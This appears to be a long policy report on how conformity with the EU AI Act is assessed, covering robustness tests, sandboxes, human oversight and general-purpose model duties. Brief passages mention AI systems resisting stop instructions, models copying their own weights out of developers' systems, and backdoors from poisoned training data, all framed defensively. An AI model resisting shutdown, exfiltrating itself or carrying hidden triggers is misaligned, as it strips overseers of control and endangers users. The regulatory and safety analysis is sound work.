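The fall in performance at a new hospital is a failure of robustness, which is even harder to define than accuracy. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the intuitive definition, that a small change in input should not cause a large change in output, is too abstract to test. An assessor must know which aspect of performance has to remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the intended use, the data and the type of model, so a system that is robust in one setting may not be in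 another.

A provider that writes "tested for robustness" in its file could mean different kinds of test, as two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images show. In one, the network looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and the researchers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, the network looked for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on both Chinese and American images. Both groups compared AUROC under the original and changed conditions, but a network that passed one test could fail the other.

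After choosing the changes, a provider can use three categories of test method, which Tamponi and colleagues take from an international technical report on neural networks. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls compared with an undisturbed reference set. Formal methods prove mathematically that the output stays within limits, but only under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For the X-ray software, statistical tests could cover different scanner models, radiation doses and patient sizes, and an expert might then judge whether the remaining failures matter clinically.

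Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can give this level of detail. The Commission's request allows standards for particular uses and asks for at least a range of technical options. The Commission's own research centre, by contrast, favours a small number of general requirements that are also clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific risks. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. They propose three layers:

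- general standards that set shared principles and terms;
- standards for each field that list the likely disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them;
- a repository, run by the standards bodies, of recommended tests, benchmarks and test environments, to which providers could add new methods and experiences.

The list of disturbances is the most useful part. It would stop an X-ray provider from testing only for blurred images while ignoring unfamiliar scanners, and an assessor could check it line by line. The repository would keep up with new methods better than a standard can, but it needs an editor who can reject submissions. Otherwise, providers could fill it with tests their own products pass.

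A claim about robustness should be as specific as one about security. The X-ray provider might state that the share of tumours its software finds falls by no more than three percentage points on images from four scanner models absent from the training data. A hospital with a fifth scanner model would then know that it needs a local trial before relying on the software.

### Testing on real people before sale

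Under Article 60 of the Act, providers can gather evidence by testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions, alone or with future deployers, before they place it on the market. This option originally applied only to Annex III systems, such as the CV-ranking tool, but the 2026 amendment extended it to products under the first group of Annex I laws. The X-ray provider still has to follow medical device law's rules on clinical studies.

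artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the main conditions. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, it counts as having approved both the plan and the test, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider must register the test. It may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months. Approval by silence is a weak safeguard when some authorities are still being set up, since a poorly designed trial could go ahead without anyone having read the plan.

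Participants must normally give informed consent. *Article 61*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, requires that they receive clear information about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience. Consent also affects the statistics, because applicants who agree to let an experimental tool read their CVs may differ from those who refuse. Some will agree only because they fear that a refusal would count against them. A good design would have recruiters choose candidates as usual while the tool ranks the same CVs in the background. The provider could then compare the tool's rankings with the recruiters' choices without anyone losing a job because of the tool.

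Under Article 60a, a country that allows such tests for cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The article keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which an AI system that brakes a car could hardly meet.

The other way is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions, under a plan agreed with an authority that supervises the work. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* says every member state must have at least one in operation, its own or shared with other countries, by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was a year earlier. The new one is only four months before the rules for the CV-ranking tool begin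 to apply, so in countries that open a sandbox just before the deadline, few providers will finish a project before they have to comply.

A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. At the end, the authority issues a report on the activities and results, which notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must "take positively into account".

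Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that sandboxes will attract enough companies. The exit report gives no presumption of conformity, and other laws, such as data protection law, continue to apply during the project. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time and directly help only the companies admitted. Ahern examined the 27 member states' preparations as of June 2025 and found a risk that they would interpret the Act differently, which could lead companies to seek out the most convenient sandbox. She wants the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to coordinate the sandboxes more firmly.

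Some scholars would go further and attach a presumption of conformity to the exit report, so that companies don't have to repeat work. The legislators were right not to do this, because a sandbox team that has spent months advising a provider is badly placed to judge the result, and a trial at two hospitals is weak evidence of how a system will perform at a third. Ahern reports that Luxembourg plans to offer participants an "assurance of compliance" and leave formal certification to notified bodies. That could work for the X-ray software, but the CV-ranking tool has no notified body, so its provider would put the report in its own file and then assess itself.

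*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) proposes technical test environments for use in self-assessment, regulatory sandboxes and assessments by notified bodies, with the infrastructure to turn isolated test results into information for regulators. If all providers of CV tools ran the same consistency tests in such an environment, authorities could see what level of performance was achievable and would have a basis for calling a particular tool's level inappropriate.

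### Who should set the threshold?

At present, the provider decides how reliable its AI system must be. The best argument for this is that the right threshold depends on how people use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two uses of software that detects skin cancer. If it replaces a dermatologist's regular check-ups of high-risk patients, they argue that it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower level of performance may be enough. Similarly, X-ray software that gives a radiologist a second opinion on every image can safely miss more tumours than software that decides which images no radiologist will read. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the AI Act's many high-risk uses. They want providers to document and justify their choices, and auditors and regulators to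 have the expertise to challenge them.

But the provider also earns more if the threshold is easy to meet, and a notified body can question the threshold only for the X-ray software. A technical standard could make thresholds more consistent, and Tamponi and colleagues want standards for individual fields that turn legal duties into measurable criteria. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, however, expect the standards to remain procedural, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. A regulator would have more authority to make such judgements, but could not set and update a threshold for every high-risk use.

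Although no single threshold can work for all AI, a regulator could still set one for a single, common use. For software that helps radiologists read screening X-rays, the regulator could require that radiologists find at least as many tumours with it as without it, with a stated level of confidence and a limit on extra false alarms. This would avoid an arbitrary percentage, but the regulator would still have to make choices, such as whether to compare the software with average radiologists or the best ones. A strict comparison could also keep useful software from hospitals that have no specialist, so the rule would need a separate threshold for them.

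There is no comparable figure for the CV-ranking tool, because employers disagree about what a correct ranking is. A minimum accuracy requirement would only reward tools that agree with whichever recruiters supplied the reference rankings. A minimum consistency requirement would be easier to defend, since hardly anyone thinks an applicant's chances should depend on the file format of their CV.

The most workable arrangement is for standards to fix the methods, including the confidence level, how to separate training and test data, and how to report failed tests. Regulators could set minimum levels for common uses where the harm is serious and current practice offers a fair comparison. Providers would set the remaining thresholds and publish them with their reasons, next to the accuracy figures they already have to declare. A hospital choosing between two products could then see that one provider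 had aimed to find 95% of tumours and the other 85%, and ask the second provider why its target was lower.

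## How is it shown that people can supervise and stop the system?

If X-ray software finds 90% of tumours, the hospital depends on a radiologist to catch the rest, just as an employer depends on a recruiter to notice when a CV-ranking tool has put a strong applicant near the bottom of the list. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

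The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. VDE adds that the deployer must use suitable input data and suspend the system if it malfunctions or creates a risk. The stop control and trained overseers in this table come from the Act itself, while the other measures and all the measurements are examples.

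| The overseer must be able to | The provider could build in | The deployer could arrange | An assessor could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | A warning about unfamiliar inputs | Training, and time to look at the original file | Share of planted errors that overseers find |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the output until the user has made a first judgement | A reasonable workload | Accuracy with correct advice, wrong advice and none |
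| Interpret the output | Reasons and confidence levels | Staff who know the subject | Whether the reasons help users to spot wrong outputs |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to change the result in one step | Freedom to disagree without a penalty | Override rates when the system is right and when it is wrong |
| Interrupt the system | A stop control that leads to a safe state | Someone on duty and a fallback procedure | Time to stop, and the state afterwards |

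A person's involvement in a decision is little evidence that they can supervise the system. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but a recruiter who approves every shortlist without reading it takes part in the decision without overseeing it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts that rule with Article 14 of the AI Act, under which the overseer need not take part in every decision but must be able to step in. The paper argues that good supervision of this kind may protect people better than requiring a human step in each decision.

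### Noticing that something is wrong

Some errors are not visible on the screen of the person supervising the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a set of questions for providers of recruitment systems. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes a typical tool that extracts information from the CVs and the job description, turns it into numbers, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist for a recruiter. If the tool fails to extract a certificate, the later steps work normally on incomplete information and the score looks plausible. A recruiter can spot the mistake only by comparing the extracted text with the CV, so the provider should display them side by side.

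The recruiter also has to check some of the applicants the tool ranked low. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs. If 14 of the other 280 applicants are well qualified, the recruiter will never know. A random sample of 10 of those 280 CVs has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the 14, and a sample of 50 has about a 94% chance. The provider can make the tool draw the sample automatically, but the employer has to pay someone to read it. A hospital faces the same problem if it lets software decide which X-rays no radiologist will see.

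### Automation bias in medical imaging

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology used a simulated AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The simulated AI's first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

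| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is large, but the figures compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would also be hard to sell.

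In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without it. The software raised a false alarm on half the scans. Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain in 63% of cases that the wrongly flagged spots were harmless. With it, that share fell to 23%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced readers were equally certain with and without it.

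Overall, the group did better with the same software. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 88% to 97%, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The differences between experience levels are uncertain because there were only three readers at each level, but a hospital that leaves night shifts to junior doctors should still want separate results for them.

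*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This share could be high even if the AI reduced the total number of errors.

A warning in the manual about automation bias does not by itself make human oversight effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. A provider might still argue that a warning is enough because Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias. The better legal argument against this is that Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*,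 by Laux and Ruschemeier, also points out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers.

### Do explanations help people to judge the output?

Many providers try to make outputs interpretable by adding explanations, such as a heatmap that marks the parts of an X-ray that influenced the result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing a heatmap and the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but fell by 4.8 points overall, and by 9.6 points among students, when it was wrong.

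On these figures, the feedback would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 74% of cases, or 58% for students. This result favours the product but is little evidence of whether the heatmap helps as an explanation, because the comparison tested the heatmap and the verdict together. To test the heatmap separately, an assessor would show users the same wrong verdicts with and without it and count the errors they catch in each condition.

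Explanations and verdicts from an AI system can also make people more confident without making them re-examine the case. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they revised their mammogram assessments after seeing AI output. Those who changed a rating often did so because the AI output showed something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. An assessor should therefore record people's confidence as well as their answers.

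### Overriding biased recommendations

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to repay. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

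Some professionals worked without AI. Others got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those users still followed its recommendations just as often as users of the fair model followed theirs.

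Neither group followed its model closely. Even when the grades clearly differed, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always doing so. But the recommendations still changed the outcome. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. The fair model removed that tendency, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. Overseers therefore rejected a lot of good advice and still let the model's bias affect their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

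*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger compliance among 528 participants. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each task presented two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI, but followed a severely biased system's recommendations about 90% of the time. This may differ from the Joint Research Centre's 55% because Wilson's participants were choosing among similarly qualified people and so had no obvious mistake to correct.

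Human oversight somewhat improved gender fairness in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On the paper's measure, where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters chose from those recommendations scored 0.791, below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched without recommendations.

Frequent overriding does not show good oversight either. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites evidence that American judges often overruled algorithmic recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. In a later study, following the recommendations would have kept considerably more people out of prison without reducing public safety. Assessors therefore cannot judge oversight by the override rate unless they also know when the system was right.

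### An illustrative test of the CV-ranking tool

The following example of a test uses invented numbers. Forty recruiters from companies likely to buy the tool each handle 20 hiring rounds at their normal pace. Each round has ten made-up CVs, of which exactly three meet every essential requirement in the job advertisement, so there is a correct shortlist even though nobody can define a correct ranking. In 16 of the rounds, the tool shortlists the right three people. In the other four, the tester makes it replace one of them with someone unqualified, for instance by deleting a certificate from the extracted text. The recruiters know that the tool makes mistakes but not how many to expect.

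| | Tool's shortlist was right | Tool's shortlist was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 640 | 160 |
| Result of the recruiters' review | 64 right shortlists spoiled (10%) | 96 wrong shortlists corrected (60%) |

The recruiters can correct 60% of the tool's errors and still make the results worse overall. Suppose that in ordinary use the tool gets 5% of its shortlists wrong. Over 1,000 rounds, the recruiters would correct 30 of the 50 wrong shortlists but spoil 95 of the 950 right ones. That would leave 115 wrong shortlists, more than twice as many as the tool would have produced alone.

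If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* the share of errors that people correct and *f* the share of right outputs that they spoil, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 5% and *d* at 60%, *f* has to stay below about 3.2%. The provider should therefore set limits for *d* and *f* before the test. It should also report the results by type of error, because correcting a shortlist that leaves out a woman for no good reason may matter more than correcting other errors.

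The 60% is uncertain. If answers from the same recruiter are moderately alike (*ρ* = 0.2 in the formula used earlier for images of the same patient), the 160 planted errors are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%. The recruiters should also complete some rounds without the tool, so that the provider can see whether they do better with it than alone.

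The test design makes recruiters look better at catching errors than they might be in real use. They meet an error in every fifth round of the test, but at work they might see one in 20 and pay less attention. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests in a non-binding guide that providers include a "forced error mode" to test whether users trust the system too much. After buying the tool, an employer could use such a mode to plant occasional errors in its recruiters' normal work, with made-up applicants so that no real applicant misses out on a job.

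### Two reviewers for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches camera footage for faces on a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. People are known to be overconfident in these systems. Walter cites a study in which British police believed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it actually did.

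A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4%. But if 15% of false matches show people so alike that everyone confirms them, both reviewers will confirm about 15%, so the second adds little. An assessor can plant false matches to measure how often both reviewers confirm the same one, and can check that neither sees the other's answer before deciding.

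EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

### When a stop control is not enough

Stopping the system must leave it in a safe state, and the provider must define that state for its product. Suppose a recruiter stops a CV-ranking tool after it has ranked 180 of 300 applications. In a safe state, no rejections go out, all 300 files remain available, and the screen marks the ranking as incomplete. An assessor can interrupt the tool at random moments, including during a network failure, and check whether it reaches that state.

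Switching off some products is dangerous. One of AESIA's examples is an AI-controlled insulin pump. If the pump stopped, the patient could be left without insulin, so a safer response might be to sound an alarm and return to a fixed dose set by a doctor. The assessor then has to test this fallback as thoroughly as the AI.

Other systems act faster than a person can follow. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes how a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 60 km/h, a car covers about three metres in that time. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, but the same constraint applies to any high-risk system. The time people need to notice a problem, decide and act, plus the time the system takes to halt, must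 be shorter than the time left before harm occurs. The provider should measure this total with realistic distractions and allow for slow responders, for example by using the time within which 95% of the people tested had reacted. If the total is too long, an automatic safeguard has to stop the system instead.

Stopping a system also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. Once an employer has rejected an applicant and hired someone else, switching off the hiring tool doesn't help that applicant. The employer could hold rejections for a few days while someone reviews a sample, leaving time to reverse a decision.

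Some AI systems have acted against an instruction to stop, so the stop control should cut off a system's access from outside instead of relying on the system to stop itself.

### What the draft standards ask for

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, went to public enquiry in the summer of 2026. The German enquiry closed on 7 October, according to DIN. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for the quality management standard, the Commission could cite the oversight standard around the end of June 2027, five months before the rules for the CV-ranking tool start to apply.

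The published table of contents lists the draft's subjects but not its requirements. The provider identifies risk scenarios and the time available to react, then chooses from continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Separate headings cover overloaded overseers, situations in which nobody can technically intervene in real time, and limits on the residual risk when a measure depends on the deployer. The clause on intervention distinguishes between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and covers the move to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of the reviewers and ways to block outputs that nobody has reviewed.

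The draft has a separate section on testing for automation bias, which is progress. But that section shares a single page with the section on awareness and the start of the clause on interpretation, so the draft probably leaves the design of the test and the pass mark to the provider. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, so hospitals and employers will depend largely on what their providers tell them.

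ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42105, is an international standard that Portail Qualité still listed as under development in July 2026. It extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, and covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life, for organisations of every type. It could help a hospital organise its own supervision. However, it offers guidance rather than requirements and, like ISO/IEC 42001, would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity.

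### Does oversight protect people or shift the blame?

Critics fear that a human overseer is mainly there for everyone else to blame. AESIA's guide lends some support to this fear, because it places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system. Those people often have the least control, since the provider determines how often the X-ray software is wrong and what the screen shows, and the hospital decides how many images a radiologist must read in an hour. Overseers can also be less free to override the system than they appear. Two of the nine radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them.

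Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that Article 14 requires only an ability to override, and that "a regulator can verify it no better than a client can".

Before sale, a provider can measure how often a sample of radiologists catches planted errors, and an authority can repeat the test, though nobody can verify how carefully a radiologist will work on a particular night. The Parliament Magazine's article called for compulsory tests of oversight while the Act was still a proposal. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommends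 clear guidelines on when to override the system, continuous monitoring of results, and feedback to decision-makers on their performance and possible biases. Participants in the experiment had also asked for guidance and feedback.

Oversight can therefore work, but a provider has to show that it works for the person and the system together. Article 14 does not expressly require a test with users, and the oversight checks that Buscemi and colleagues collected don't include one. A provider should not count the overseer as a safeguard in its risk analysis until it has tested the system with realistic users.

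Published results would also make it harder to blame individuals. If a provider's own test shows that recruiters miss 40% of planted errors, an employer cannot credibly blame every missed error on a recruiter's negligence.

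## What can be assessed when the system runs on a general-purpose model?

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking tool pays another company for access to the language model inside it. The provider can still test the finished tool with hidden text, reshuffled applicants and real recruiters, but it cannot easily check how the other company made the model. The AI Act gives the provider only a limited right to find out.

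### Separate duties for the model and the system

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a tool is built on another company's model, the AI Act regulates the tool and the model separately. The tool's provider must assess it before sale. The model falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which has applied since 2 August 2025, and its developer does not need approval before releasing it. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

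Article 53 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the main duties are to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products that use a model. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

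The provider of a CV tool cannot rely on the results of this work alone, because they concern different harms. Even if a developer shows convincingly that its model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, a tool that runs on the model could still rank women lower than equally qualified men.

### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail on Article 55 is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the final text. Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not sign must show compliance in other ways. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

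In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Under that chapter, a developer must always examine four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises:

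- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** the model could help someone cause an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could make large or sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could be used to distort what many people, or a few powerful ones, believe or do.

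The developer must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or public health. It then tests the model with methods such as benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task. The tests must try to bring out the model's full abilities, because a poor result may only reflect poor prompting. Outside evaluators normally take part, and a developer that uses none must justify this to the AI Office. After release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

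The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. An invented example of a tier for cyber offence is "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". The developer must leave a safety margin in case it underestimated the model in testing or someone gets past the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again before going ahead.

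Outsiders see more of this work than they do under internal control, but the developer still writes the tiers and takes the decision.

The security rules protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The developer must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for a major attack. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the developer's systems. These rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

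Someone inside the company has to be responsible for all this. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, the European Commission interprets the relevant commitment and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It covers four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Who can hold it under the Code |
|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
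| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the arrangements work | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The Commission's report focuses on this division of responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification, and turns it into a checklist. The most useful rule separates the third role from the second, because an executive with a launch date to meet is badly placed to question the launch. An assessor can check an organisation chart quickly, but the chart doesn't show whether anyone listens to the chief risk officer.

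### What the AI Office receives, and when

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which they would no longer be. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that an official can see what the model did.

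| Time | The developer's duty under the Code |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks before release | Approve its general safety framework, and give the AI Office access within five business days |
| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| Up to 15 business days after release | Deliver the full report late, if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
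| At least every six months | Update the report for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Send a first incident report |

The AI Office may therefore first see the full report after customers have started using the model, and a lack of response from the Office does not count as approval.

### What the CV-tool provider can find out

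The Model Report goes to the AI Office, not to the developer's customers, so the CV-tool provider has to rely mainly on the documentation that Article 53 requires the developer to give companies like it. Under the Code, the provider can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The developer must normally answer within 14 days, but may protect its trade secrets.

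| The provider's question | What it can expect | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | The types and origins of the data, how the developer selected them, and a public summary | The data themselves |
| Did anyone look for poisoned data? | An answer to a specific request, if the provider needs it to comply | The full results, or a way to repeat the tests |
| How well does the model judge CVs? | General capabilities and limitations | Results for this use |
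| Will the model change? | Documentation that the developer keeps up to date | A fixed period of notice before an update |

Poisoning is the hardest of these to assess. The Code mentions reviewing training data for signs of tampering, but only as one way to gather information about systemic risk. The CV-tool provider has a good argument for asking the developer about the results, because Article 15(5) requires the provider to address attacks on pre-trained components. The developer might reply only that it screens its data. The provider's own backdoor tests will probably miss triggers it has not thought of, so its technical documentation should state which claims it verified and which it took on trust.

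Updates are easier to deal with by contract. The provider can insist on a fixed version of the model, advance notice of a replacement, and enough time to run both versions on the same CVs. Without these terms, a provider that tested its tool in March might have no evidence about the model its customers are using in April.

A similar problem would arise if the provider of the X-ray software built it on someone else's general-purpose model. A notified body can demand the training data where relevant, but the provider would have only the X-rays it used for further training. Unless the model's developer cooperates, the notified body must decide whether tests of the finished software make up for the data it cannot examine.

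The 2024 wording of Article 25(4) is meant to prevent this. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The parties settle the details themselves, though the AI Office may recommend voluntary template contract terms. A start-up that clicks to accept a large developer's standard contract will have little say in its terms.

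Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from Article 25(4), unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A volunteer who publishes a program that extracts text from PDFs therefore has no duty under that article to the CV-tool provider, but the developer of an openly licensed language model does. This difference fits poorly with Article 53(2), which exempts developers of openly licensed models without systemic risk from the documentation duties. On a literal reading, such a developer need not prepare documentation for customers in general, but must sign an agreement with each customer that builds a high-risk system. That seems hard to do when anyone can download the model anonymously.

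An openly available model still has advantages for an assessor. The system's provider can keep one version indefinitely, examine the weights and run thousands of attacks without asking anyone's permission, but it usually cannot examine the training data.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office has opened a channel where companies that build on a supplier's model can complain if the supplier refuses to cooperate. National authorities investigating a high-risk system can obtain the model's documentation through the office. These authorities might therefore learn more about the model after the system goes on sale than the system's provider could before.

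### Who becomes the provider?

A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a model is the tool's provider under the ordinary rules. Article 25 covers a different case, where someone gives a high-risk purpose to a finished AI system that was not high-risk. If an employer sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider and must carry out the conformity assessment.

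Under Article 25(2), again in the 2024 wording, the chatbot's original provider must then cooperate closely with the employer, including by supplying the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

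Chatbot companies have a second reason to exclude high-risk uses, because the chatbot itself could otherwise count as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Ideally, employers would then buy a tool designed and assessed for recruitment. Some will keep using the chatbot for recruitment, perhaps without realising that they have become providers.

Changing the model can also shift responsibility. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A CV-tool provider that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand CVs will stay far below that threshold, but it remains responsible for the whole tool, including whatever the fine-tuning changed.

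### Agents

An AI agent could do more than rank CVs. It could also book the interviews, write to the applicants and update the personnel database. It carries out the intermediate steps without needing approval for each one, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The Act does not define agents. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, since the general definition of an AI system already covers them.

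Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do and match each category to the laws that apply to it. The legal requirements depend on the field where the agent is used, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, so they can be quite different for two agents with identical software. For example, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that drafts marketing emails usually is not.

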